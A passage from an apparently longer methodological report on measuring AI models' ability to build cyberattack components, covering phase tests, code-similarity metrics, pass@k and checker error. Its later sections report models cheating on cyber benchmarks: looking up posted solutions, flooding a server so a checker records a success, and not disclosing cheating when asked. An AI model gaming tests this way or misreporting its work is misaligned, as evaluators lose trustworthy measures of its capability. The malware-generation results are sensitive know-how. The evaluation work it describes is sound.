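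Phase tests are also quicker and easier to run and repeat, because the evaluator does not have to build a whole network or wait for the model to work through it. They can detect progress while the end-to-end score is still zero, and defenders can use the results to see which phase needs attention.

### What the division can hide

Real attacks can go through the same phase more than once. In Google's description of an end-to-end challenge, the attacker does reconnaissance, exploits a weakness, maps the network and then exploits another weakness. The two exploitation steps start from different places and may need different skills, so a single exploitation score cannot measure both.

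One action can also serve several phases. Rodriguez and colleagues list content injection (inserting malicious material into someone's network traffic) under both weaponization and command and control. An evaluator who adds up phase scores has to decide whether to count a successful injection once or twice.

Averaging success rates across phases can also hide a failure in a hard phase behind successes in easy ones. In the ransomware study, the larger model's success rates on the server averaged 84% over seven tasks, but it read the chosen files in only one run out of ten.

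Phases that the evaluator leaves out do not lower the average. The ransomware study's scores, for example, do not cover breaking in. Such gaps can also be harder to spot. Rodriguez and colleagues list 32 representative techniques that their challenges covered. Eight come under exploitation and only four under weaponization, although their experts estimated that weaponization costs more than three times as much. All four entries for actions on objectives are ways of taking data out, even though the thirteen attacks included destructive ones such as NotPetya. No entry involves persuading a person, even though phishing is one of the seven chains.

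The format probably explains part of this bias. A capture-the-flag exercise works well for testing whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program, because success can reveal a hidden piece of text. It works less well for testing a deceptive email, whose success depends on how the recipient reacts.

Broad categories can make coverage look more complete than it is. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) built seven attack scenarios that included all 14 of the ATT&CK tactics then in use, but only 161 of the 216 techniques (75%). An evaluator should publish the full list of phases and techniques, with results left blank for the untested ones, so that readers can see what the score omits.

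### Labels are not results

ATT&CK labels describe what a generated program's code does or is for, but the code may still fail or not even run. An evaluator who scored the program from its labels to save work could therefore count a failed exfiltration attempt as a success. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that disables security monitoring only under certain conditions. The label for impairing defences is correct, but in a sandbox without those conditions the program may leave every defence intact.

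Some ATT&CK labels do not imply a hostile purpose. Xuan and colleagues explain that "Process Discovery" applies to any code that lists the programs running on a machine, so an ordinary task manager would qualify. "Data Staged", by contrast, requires evidence that the program is gathering data in order to send it out. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an Android app's permission to use a sensitive function does not prove that the app abuses it. Its system can attach an ATT&CK label only after finding a concrete behaviour that matches, and a separate model then checks the evidence.

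An evaluator also cannot safely copy labels from a malware family to a new sample. Xuan and colleagues collected eight real malicious programs, but only two came with detailed reports on the sample itself. MITRE had labels for the families of the other six, but the team did not treat these as ground truth because members of a family can implement different techniques. Even in the two detailed reports, the team had to remove techniques that belonged to other stages of the attack or to separate programs.

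Expert reports can also miss many techniques. The team's tool, TTPDetect, recovered 85.7% of the techniques in the two reports (apparently six out of seven). It also found an average of 10.5 more per program that the team confirmed by hand. So a missing label may mean only that an analyst did not look for that technique.

Language models make labelling faster but introduce their own errors. When asked to label one function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct technique and four wrong ones. TTPDetect uses the same model but gives it related code and a checklist for each technique. In a test on 14 techniques, about 93% of its labels were correct, and it found about 94% of the labels it should have. On real malware, 87% of its labels were correct.

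### What makes a phase testable

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by giving each phase a named input, a named output and an observable end state. "Reconnaissance" alone is too vague to test. A testable version would give the model access to a small test network and ask it to list the machines there. The model completes the phase when its list matches the network the evaluator built.

Named inputs make loops easier to handle because exploiting a public website and exploiting a machine inside the network become separate tests. Named outputs let the evaluator score each result separately when one action serves several phases. A clearly stated output might have prevented the conflicting scores for picking files in the ransomware study.

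Operational security does not work as a separate phase to test, because staying hidden produces no output and has no natural end. It works better as a condition on other phases. For example, a test could require the model to copy a given file to a given place without triggering an alert from a specified monitoring system.

The evaluator also has to ensure that the end state will show up in the records. Tan and colleagues found that the best single log source captured fewer than 40% of the steps in their attacks. Combining two complementary sources recovered about 1.6 times as many steps, and the choice of sources mattered more than their number. If the evaluator doesn't choose the log sources until after the run, they may be unable to tell whether a phase failed or left no trace in the logs.

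## Testing whether a generated component works

Once an evaluator has set a definite end state for a phase, they need to test whether the model's component reaches it. The table lists the five kinds of test researchers use, from weakest to strongest. The last column applies each test to the backup routine that should copy every file in the Accounts folder to an external disk.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | A faulty backup routine that passes |
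|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to known code | The generated code and a reference program | A similarity score | One that matches the reference except for the name of the folder |
| Parsing | The generated code | Valid or invalid | One that deletes the files instead of copying them |
| Running without error | The code and a machine to run it on | An error message or none | One that silently skips every subfolder |
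| Showing the expected behaviour | Records of what the generated program and a reference program did | The overlap between the records | One that creates all the right files but leaves them empty |
| Meeting the specification | The code, prepared inputs and the results they should give | A pass or fail for each input | One that fails only in a case nobody tested, such as a very long file name |

A program must parse to run and must run to do anything, so a component that fails the parsing or running test will also fail the tests below that one in the table. A component can fail the resemblance test and still work, because a correct program may look nothing like the reference.

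### Resemblance to known code

Comparing generated code with a reference takes little effort because the evaluator doesn't have to run either program. Most of the measures come from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or symbols. For each length from one to four, the evaluator calculates the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the generated text is shorter than the reference.

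If the reference is the plain-English command "copy every file in Accounts to the disk" and a model writes "copy every file in Documents to the disk", the output matches seven of eight single words, five of seven two-word sequences, three of six three-word sequences and one of five four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.5, so the command scores 0.5 even though it copies the wrong folder. "Duplicate the whole Accounts folder onto the disk" would do the job but scores zero because it shares no three consecutive words with the reference.

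The same problem occurs in real code. Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, describe a line that checks whether a number is odd. Changing one character makes it check whether the number is even, but the two lines are 94% similar by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A correct line that compared two pieces of text differently from the reference scored only 47%.

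Researchers trained two models, now long outdated, to turn English descriptions into short pieces of attack code in either Python or assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. They judged every output by hand and compared their verdicts with 23 automatic measures. By hand, they found 53% of the assembly snippets and 59% of the Python ones correct. The automatic measures' scores for the same output ranged from 17% to 87% for assembly and from 5% to 91% for Python.

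ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, averaged 53% on the assembly code, the same as the share of snippets that people judged correct. The figures matched because errors cancelled out, with correct snippets averaging 74% instead of 100% and wrong ones averaging 28% instead of zero. An evaluator relying on ROUGE-2 would have got the overall success rate right without knowing which snippets worked.

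BLEU, when set to compare runs of up to four words, was among the measures that tracked human verdicts worst. Liguori and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the code. The average assembly snippet had fewer than five words or symbols, which leaves little room for a run of four. Wrong assembly snippets averaged 39% on this measure and correct Python snippets averaged 37%, so no single pass mark could work for both languages.

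Requiring an exact match with the reference avoids passing wrong code but rejects a lot of working code. The share of correct snippets that differed from the reference was 21% in assembly and 57% in Python.

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) asked developers to grade how helpful generated Python code was for a given task. One task was to join three strings of text. A model's answer used the wrong strings and joined nothing, but scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU. For one-line programs, a gap of less than five points between two models did not reliably show which one the developers would prefer. The developers gave opinions without running tests, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether code works.

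Average scores can also hide the difference between a model that gives perfect answers half the time and one that may never produce anything usable. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that a model scoring 100 on half its answers and zero on the rest has the same average as one scoring 50 on every answer.

Text similarity measures still have some use, because writing good tests for each new kind of task takes a lot of work, and when two programs both fail, a similarity score may show which is closer to working. But a model can also score high by reproducing code it has memorized. Evtikhiev and Sokolov found that OpenAI's Codex model reproduced reference programs from one of their datasets, so they excluded it from that comparison.

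### Programs that build and run

A parser checks only whether code follows the grammar of its language. In the tests by Liguori and colleagues, 72% of the wrong assembly snippets and 79% of the wrong Python ones passed that check.

Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, set a somewhat higher bar by counting how many requests led to a finished program. They gave 120 descriptions of malicious behaviour to eight small open-weight models, once for Windows and once for Linux, for a total of 1,920 requests. For each request, the scaffold had the model plan the work and write the parts separately, then combined the parts and packaged the result as an executable file. This produced 977 executables, a success rate of 51%, with a range from 35% for the weakest model to 81% for the strongest. The average was 30% when a model had to write the whole program in one go.

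The other 943 requests failed for several reasons:

- 248 produced malformed or incomplete code
- 196 needed a library that was missing or the wrong version
- 171 produced parts that did not fit together
- 142 failed during packaging
- 186 had more than one of these problems

These failures measure different things. The 171 conflicts between parts are failures of coherence, since each part might have worked separately. Some of the 196 library failures may reflect the evaluator's machine more than the model, because installing the right library could have fixed them.

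In this study, "executable" means that the packaging software produced a file that a computer can start. Packaging bundles a Python script with the software it needs to run, but does not check what the script does. A script that looks for its files in a folder that does not exist will still build.

Saha and Shukla also ran the programs in a sandbox and analysed the recorded behaviour. Every program showed at least three ATT&CK tactics, and an automatic tool recognised scanning in 67% of them. Classifiers trained on other software detected between 63% and 76% of the programs, which Saha and Shukla take as confirmation that the programs carry out meaningful malicious actions.

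These results suggest that many of the programs do something, but they do not show that any program did what its description asked. The paper does not report testing each one against its objective. The sandbox had no network connection, so a program that was supposed to send data out could not have succeeded. Packaging could account for some of the labels, since a packaged program may unpack and read files when it starts. Packaging harmless scripts the same way would have shown how many labels and alerts to expect from any packaged program.

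Running without an error message is also weak evidence that a program works. The encryption code in the 2025 ransomware study ran but applied the cipher wrongly. Programs often contain instructions to continue after an error, which can keep a failure out of the log. The test can also fail a working program. For example, a sandbox that stops every program after 15 seconds would record a failure for a backup routine that correctly waits until midnight.

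### Why broken programs go undetected

Saha and Shukla submitted all 977 programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 75 antivirus engines. On average across the eight models, 45.71% of the programs (about 447) were not flagged by any engine. They conclude that existing detection systems do not adequately recognise how these programs are built.

The generated programs that antivirus engines fail to detect can include both working programs that evade detection and programs that do not work at all. If a broken program stops before it reaches the harmful part, an engine that monitors behaviour has nothing harmful to detect. An engine that compares files with known malware may find no match because the code is too garbled.

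Without testing whether the programs work, an evaluator cannot tell how many working programs evade detection. Suppose 40 out of 100 programs work and 46 go undetected. Those 46 might all be broken, meaning the engines caught every working program, or they might include all 40 working programs, meaning the engines caught none of them. An evaluator who wants to measure evasion should first find out which programs work, then report the detection rate for those alone.

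### Comparing what programs do

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato et al., 2026) compared the behaviour of generated programs with that of existing malicious code in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. The team assembled 1,944 samples (817 malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands), each with an English description. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on most of the samples, then had the models write code for 236 held-out descriptions.

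The researchers ran each generated script and its original in separate copies of the same virtual machine, with security software off and a simulated network. They then applied 198 detection rules to the logs. Each rule detects a particular kind of suspicious activity, so the set of rules a script triggers roughly summarises its behaviour.

If G is the set of rules triggered by the generated script and R the set triggered by the original, the team's four measures are:

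- Jaccard similarity: |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|, the number of shared rules divided by the number that either script triggered.
- Dice similarity: 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|), twice the number of shared rules divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes.
- Exact match: 1 if the two sets are identical, and 0 if they are not.
- Symmetric difference: the number of rules that only one of the two scripts triggered.

Suppose the original triggers rules {A, B, C, D} and the generated script triggers {A, B, C, E}. They share three of the five distinct rules, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The Dice similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The exact match is 0, and the symmetric difference is 2. Dice is higher than Jaccard unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common, so one study's Dice score is not directly comparable with another's Jaccard score.

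The best model, DeepSeek-Coder, had a median Jaccard similarity of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts matched the original exactly. The table shows percentages for all four models. The last column gives the results after the team compressed the models to four bits per parameter so that they could run on weaker hardware.

| Model | Scripts that parse | Exact match | Exact match, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
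| DeepSeek-Coder | 93.4 | 48.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 86.8 | 46.6 | 39.2 |
| Yi-Coder | 84.7 | 41.3 | 40.2 |
| Unnamed model | 78.8 | 30.8 | 32.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder's median score adds little to its rate of perfect scores. Half its scripts scored at least 84.5%, but 48.4% had a perfect score, so fewer than 2% fell between the median and a perfect score. The other half could all have scored around 80% or close to zero without changing the median. The median symmetric difference of one rule has the same limitation. Pianese and colleagues describe the mismatches as near misses and report that scores cluster at the high end, but a lower quartile would have been better evidence.

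Pairs that trigger no rules need a decision from the evaluator. If both scripts trigger nothing, Jaccard and Dice come to zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The team avoided this by excluding every pair in which the original triggered no rule, which reduced the test set from 236 to 212. Counting all 24 excluded pairs as matches would raise DeepSeek-Coder's exact match rate to about 54%, and counting them all as failures would lower it to about 43%. The exclusion also means that the scores do not penalise a model for suspicious behaviour where the original showed none. (None of the four models' rates corresponds to a whole number of scripts out of 212, so the denominators may have varied slightly.)

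Two scripts match exactly if they trigger the same rules, even if their effects differ. For example, copying either Documents or Accounts would trigger a rule that detects folder copying. Some rules check a log of the script's text, so a suspicious command may trigger them even if it fails. The team do not report how often two runs of the same original script triggered identical rules, which would show how high a perfect imitation could score.

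The team's sampling percentages imply that about 113 of the 236 test samples were one-line commands. These probably trigger fewer rules than full scripts, which would make an exact match easier, but the published rates combine the two groups. The descriptions also set out each script's operations step by step, so the scores measure how well a model turns a plan into code and provide little evidence of whether it could have made the plan.

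The compressed models show how far the weaker tests can diverge from behaviour. Compression left DeepSeek-Coder's parsing rate almost unchanged but lowered its exact match rate by 12.5 points. It lowered Yi-Coder's parsing rate by 16 points but its exact match rate by only one. Compressed DeepSeek-Coder still scored highest on two of the three text measures, although it came third of the four in exact matches.

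Clean code is no better a guide to whether a script works. Microsoft's code checker found no faults in 44% of DeepSeek-Coder's scripts, compared with 39% of the original malware they imitated, but the model's scripts reproduced the originals' behaviour less than half the time.

### Testing against the specification

A unit test runs a program on an input for which the evaluator already knows the correct result, such as a folder with known contents. The program passes if it produces that result, regardless of how it is written.

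Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, used unit tests to find out whether very small models could write working attack code. They tested seven open-weight models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The models had to write code to list the files in a directory and its subdirectories, and code to create a backdoor, a hidden way into a machine. They had to do each task in Python and in Lua, a language much rarer in training data.

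Each program went through a series of checks, which stopped at the first failure. The scaffold first checked that the program parsed, then that it had the required structure and used the required functions. Only then did it run the program in a sandbox with the unit tests. The team sorted failures by the first check a program failed:

- Syntax error: the program does not parse.
- Constraint error: it parses but lacks something the task requires.
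- Runtime error: it passes both of those checks but fails when it runs.

The smaller models failed mostly at the first two stages, while more of the largest model's failures came at runtime. The stage of failure shows an evaluator how close a model is to working code, which the failure rate alone does not. However, the categories give shares of each model's failures, so a model with a high share of runtime errors may still have few of them. Each program also counts only once, under its earliest error, so it may still fail at a later stage after its syntax is corrected.

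One of the team's experiments supports this. Forcing the models to follow a formal grammar while generating code consistently reduced the share of working programs, although the team had expected it to help. The reduction was largest for the most capable models.

A program can violate a constraint and still do its job. When one version of the listing task specified which libraries the model could use, the largest model's estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts at the Python task fell from 72% to zero. A program that listed every file correctly but used a forbidden library would still count as a failure, so the zero may partly reflect trouble following the restriction.

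The amount of guidance also changed the ranking of the models. With a short request for the Python listing task, the chance of a success in five attempts was 81% for the 500-million-parameter model and 72% for the largest, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the team spelled out the steps, the largest model reached nearly 100% and the smaller one fell to 20%. A score on a specification test therefore depends on the wording of the task as well as the model.

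Hortea and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only two tasks and two languages, and they wrote all the prompts and examples themselves. They also allowed very little variation in the models' output, which may have kept the smaller models from finding unusual solutions that worked. Their tests do not measure how robust a program is or whether security software would detect it, and adding unusual cases could change the scores.

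### One success in five attempts, or five in a row

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Hortea and colleagues therefore generated ten programs for each request and reported pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k generated programs will work.

To derive it, suppose that c of n attempts succeeded, and that someone picks k of the n at random. Let C(n, k) stand for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The chance of picking at least one success is therefore:

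pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 3 of 10 attempts succeed. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds, called pass@5, is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Averaged over many sets of ten attempts, the formula above gives the right answer. A simpler method is to take 30% as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, but this method's answers are too low on average.

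An evaluator may instead want to know the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The equivalent of the pass@k formula is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which gives zero here because there were only three successes. A model that is very likely to succeed at least once in five attempts can therefore be very unlikely to succeed in all five.

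Ten attempts are also too few to estimate accurately either the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds or the chance that all five do. If three of ten attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Over that range, the chance of at least one success in five rises from 29% to more than 99%, and the chance of five in a row rises from almost zero to 12%.

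The study's results show that pass@5 can make a model look more reliable than it is. When given a short request for the Python listing task, the largest model succeeded in 18% of attempts, but its pass@5 was 72%. One success in ten attempts is enough for a pass@5 of 50%. The team repeated each set of ten attempts ten times, and the 18% and 72% averages match eight sets with two successes and two sets with one.

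The headline result is that the largest model reached a pass@5 of 100% on the listing task in both languages when given a step-by-step description and worked examples. With ten attempts, six successes are enough for that score, because any five attempts must then include a success. The score therefore does not by itself show that the model is reliable.

The two measures can rank methods differently. In Lua, the largest model succeeded in 36% of attempts when it received all the steps at once, with a pass@5 of 91%. When it received one step at a time, it succeeded in 71% of attempts, but its pass@5 fell to 75%. The 71% and 75% figures are consistent with seven sets in which all ten attempts succeeded, one set with a single success and two with none. Attempts in the same set apparently tended to succeed or fail together, so raising 71% to the fifth power would greatly underestimate the chance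 of five successes in a row.

Averaging over different tasks creates a similar problem. A model that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails the rest has an average pass@1 of 50%, and its average pass@5 and chance of five successes in a row are also 50%. A model with a 50% chance of success at every task has the same pass@1, but its pass@5 is 97% and its chance of five successes in a row is 3%. Evaluators should therefore calculate these figures for each task before averaging them.

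The right measure depends on how the component would be used. Pass@k suits an attacker who can try code privately and keep what works. It assumes the attacker has a way to identify the working attempt, as the unit tests did in this study. Without one, the attacker has to pick an attempt at random, and pass@1 is the better guide. The chance that every attempt succeeds matters when a component has to work on each of several machines, or when a single failure would alert the defender. If evaluators publish the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can estimate all three measures.

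## Who or what decides that a step succeeded

Every success rate depends on a checker, because an evaluator, like an attacker choosing among several attempts, needs a way to tell which attempts worked. The checker can be a program that inspects the result, another model that reads the log, the model that did the work, or a human expert. All four make mistakes, and even a modest error rate can badly distort the score of a model that usually fails.

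### Programs that inspect the end state

For the backup routine, such a program would compare the copied files with the originals and ignore the routine's own messages.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had models write harmful add-on tools for AI agents and used a separate check for each of 13 malicious behaviours. Each check sets up artificial files, databases or accounts, runs the tool, and looks for the intended effect. The deletion check creates a file and later confirms that it is gone. The encryption check also recovers the original file with a key that the researchers control. This step would have exposed any unrecoverable files in the 2025 ransomware study.

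Other checks in the set are weaker. The check for harvesting credentials confirms that the tool read a file of fake credentials, so it may pass a tool that does nothing with them. The check for hijacking a processor tests whether usage exceeds a threshold, so the success rate depends partly on where the researchers set that threshold.

*ORCAGen* (Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues, 2026) validated defensive code in a similar way. Its models wrote small, controlled malware samples and defences meant to mislead the malware. The team compiled both, ran them together in an isolated virtual machine, and used the execution traces and logs to confirm that the defence had changed the outcome.

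### Models that read the log

Some criteria are hard to check with a program, such as whether a security tester stayed within the agreed limits. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell and Harley, 2025) used models to assess the logs of AI agents carrying out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). The models answered simple yes-or-no questions, and the best one had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human experts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the two were equal, 17% of the model's "yes" answers would be wrong, and it would miss 17% of the cases where the experts answered "yes".

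A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it examines. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a model that saw only the request and the reply could only guess whether they were present. It caught between 34% and 76% of them, but flagged correct runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

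In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) had a model search the logs of security exercises for cheating. The model did well on short logs but missed signs of cheating in logs with more than 100 messages, so the team added a program that flagged suspicious commands and searches. Because the program raised many false alarms, the model reviewed the flags in context, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

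### Models that check their own work

Self-checking needs no second model and can catch some errors, as when the ransomware prototype's model read the log and tried again. However, the check may repeat the original error, as in the backup script that copied the wrong folder and then checked that same folder.

Models' own accounts of whether they cheated are also unreliable. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations attempted it, and that the models did not reliably disclose this when asked. They called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

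Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but it was also one of the 22 models they tested, so it judged its own logs. Its measured rate of attempted cheating was the second lowest. That rate may well be accurate, since the same judge found a lot of cheating by other Claude models, but using a different judge for Sonnet's logs would have removed the doubt.

### Human experts

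Evaluators usually judge the other checkers by comparing them with human experts, but experts are too slow to check everything. For example, the logs that Kouremetis and colleagues analysed contain about 168,000 messages. Having people check a random sample is a practical compromise.

*SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate computers, compared a model judge's verdicts with those of reviewers on 100 runs. The reviewers used the task description, the log, the final response and the files produced, and did not see the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs. In the other four, the judge counted the attack as a success and the reviewers considered it a failure.

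The judge's error rate on failed attacks is higher than the 4% overall rate implied by the 96% agreement. The study also reports a kappa of 0.911, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Both figures fit only if 36 or 68 of the 100 runs failed, so the judge accepted either 4 of 36 failures (11%) or 4 of 68 (6%) as successes.

The researchers also tested whether the judge was biased in one direction and found no evidence that it was (p = 0.125), but the sample was too small for the test to detect a bias. There were only four disagreements, all in the same direction, and 0.125 is the lowest p-value the test can produce with four.

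### How checker errors distort a score

Two error rates are enough to work out the distortion. Let p be the true success rate. Let s be the checker's sensitivity, the share of real successes it accepts, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of failures it accepts. The reported success rate is then:

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model produces 1,000 components, of which 200 work. A checker with a sensitivity of 95% accepts 190 of the working components. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it also accepts 80 of the 800 failures. The evaluator reports 270 successes, or 27%, when the true rate is 20%. Only about 70% of the accepted components work.

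The same checker does much more damage to low scores than to high ones:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of accepted components that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2% | 12% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 70% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% | 97% |

A model that can't do the task at all still scores 10%. When the true success rate is above about 67%, the checker's missed successes outnumber its false acceptances, so the reported rate is slightly too low.

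An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With the figures above, the estimated true rate is (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 20%. This estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the false-positive rate were 5% instead of 10%, the true rate would be 24%, and if it were 15%, the true rate would be 15%.

### Retrying until the checker accepts

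Many scaffolds let a model retry until the checker accepts its output. The checker in the example accepts each attempt with a probability of 27%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a run ends in a reported success within n attempts is 1 − 0.73ⁿ, which is 96% for ten attempts and 99.8% for twenty.

However, retrying does not change the share of accepted components that work. Each attempt has a 19% chance of producing a working component that the checker accepts, and a 27% chance of producing any component that it accepts. An accepted component therefore has a 19/27 chance of working, or about 70%, whichever attempt produced it. Retrying raises the true success rate from 20% to almost 70%, but the reported rate is close to 100%.

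The loop also hides differences between models. A model with a true success rate of 2% would need eight or nine attempts on average to get a component accepted, but its reported rate would also be near 100%, even though only 16% of its accepted components would work. The results may be worse still if the scaffold passes the checker's feedback to the model, because the model may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task.

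In *MalTool*, the share of tools that worked without the checker ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the model and the behaviour. When the model retried until the checker accepted a tool, the share was 100% for all 13 behaviours and all three main models. Retrying until acceptance almost guarantees this result, so the 100% describes the model, the loop and the checker together. Hu and colleagues tested accepted tools further, usually on ten new inputs, but they used the same kind of check, which would miss the same kinds of failure.

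The researchers' best evidence that the accepted tools work is a manual test. They put the generated code into ordinary tools and ran 130 of them, and the malicious behaviour worked every time. This implies a failure rate below 3% at the 95% confidence level. However, all the code tested came from gpt-oss-20b, so the test provides little evidence about tools from the other two models.

Ahmed and colleagues published both first-attempt and final results. On the first attempt, each of their five models produced working defences in between 4 and 15 of the 15 scenarios. After up to three rounds of corrections, all five reached 15. The team then tried validated defences on 150 real malware samples and fully neutralised 144. This test measures how well the defences transfer to new malware more than checker error, but its result does not depend on the samples used to approve the code.

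### Faulty scoring in published benchmarks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular AI agent benchmarks for two kinds of flaw. A benchmark lacks outcome validity if its checker can accept a failure or reject a success. It lacks task validity if a model can complete a task without the skill being tested, or cannot complete it even with that skill. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

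A flaw in one customer service benchmark let an agent that did nothing score 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The benchmark included impossible requests and counted an unchanged database as the right response to them. In OSWorld, by contrast, changes to live websites had broken the checks for some of the browser tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score on them by 28 percentage points.

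The team also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the checker searched the database log for a particular command, which could appear there without the database executing it. This inflated performance by 32.5%, which is probably the source of the paper's rounded headline figure of 33%. In another check, agents could reach a supposedly blocked server directly because it was on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10% after the team closed that route.

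Later audits have found similar problems. One of them, BenchJack (by Wang and colleagues, cited in Kouremetis and colleagues), found that an agent could get near-perfect scores on most of ten prominent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### Cheating by the tested model

A model can also exploit such flaws during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published examples in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, GPT-5 found an answer in a solution posted online. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific software vulnerability to make a server unresponsive. It flooded the server with data instead, and the checker recorded a success because the server had stopped responding.

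These two cases have different implications for risk. The Cybench result is weak evidence of the model's ability to attack a real system, because a real system has no published answer to look up. The flooded server did stop working, so that result is false only as a measure of whether the model could exploit the specified flaw.

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Kouremetis and colleagues report that CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs and that another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. They themselves found it in 37.1% of successful runs when the instructions didn't forbid it. They gave the models web access and counted any search for a solution as cheating, so a model that found nothing and then solved the exercise itself would still count as having cheated.

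The team recommend reporting a "solve rate", which counts only passes with no sign of cheating. This figure is useful but can underestimate capability. The table gives results for four of the models on 23 exercises. The standard instruction was not to cheat, and the severe one added a threat of automatic failure.

| Model | No instruction: passes (clean) | Standard: passes (clean) | Severe: passes (clean) |
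|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 8 (6) | 10 (9) | 7 (7) |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 (9) | 14 (13) | 14 (14) |

GPT-5.4 passed ten exercises when it wasn't told not to cheat, but only two of those passes were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. When told not to cheat, it solved nine exercises cleanly, so two was a poor estimate of its ability. Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from eight to 20 with the instruction. Each model attempted each exercise only once per instruction, and the team warn that differences of four or fewer could be due to chance, but both increases are larger.

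The treatment of cheating can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. In June 2026 the non-profit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR (2026) calculated it in three ways:

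| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it avoided. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

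### What a report should disclose

A report should identify the checker, what it examined, and how many attempts each tested model had. If the checker is a model, readers need to know which one and whether it also produced any of the work it judged.

The report should also give the checker's measured sensitivity and false-positive rate, preferably for each kind of task. Evaluators can estimate both by running the checker on components with known results, including plausible failures such as a backup routine that creates empty files. Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that a model judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people.

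People should then check a random sample of the evaluation's own outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample needs to include rejected outputs, because accepted ones alone cannot show how many real successes the checker missed. Its size also matters, because even if experts examine 100 accepted components and find that all of them work, up to 3.6% of the accepted components could still be failures, at the 95% confidence level.

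A report should state how it scores cheating and give the results under the alternative rules, as METR did. This is still uncommon. Kouremetis and colleagues tested models from seven developers. Four of those developers publish evaluations of cyber capability, but none of them says it has audited those results for cheating.

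## Testing whether a multi-step campaign stays coherent

A checker can approve every step of a run without showing that the steps belong to one attack. The evidence for coherence in the 2025 ransomware study came mostly from judging the final notes without a published rubric, and every note passed. A better test uses signs of coherence that two people could count in the same log and agree on.

### Five measures of coherence

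The table lists five such signs. The last column uses a hypothetical agent (a model that chooses its own actions one after another) whose job is to back up the Accounts folder.

| Measure | What to count | A failure during the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Use of earlier results | Steps that use the right earlier result, out of those that need one | The agent finds the Accounts folder, then copies Documents |
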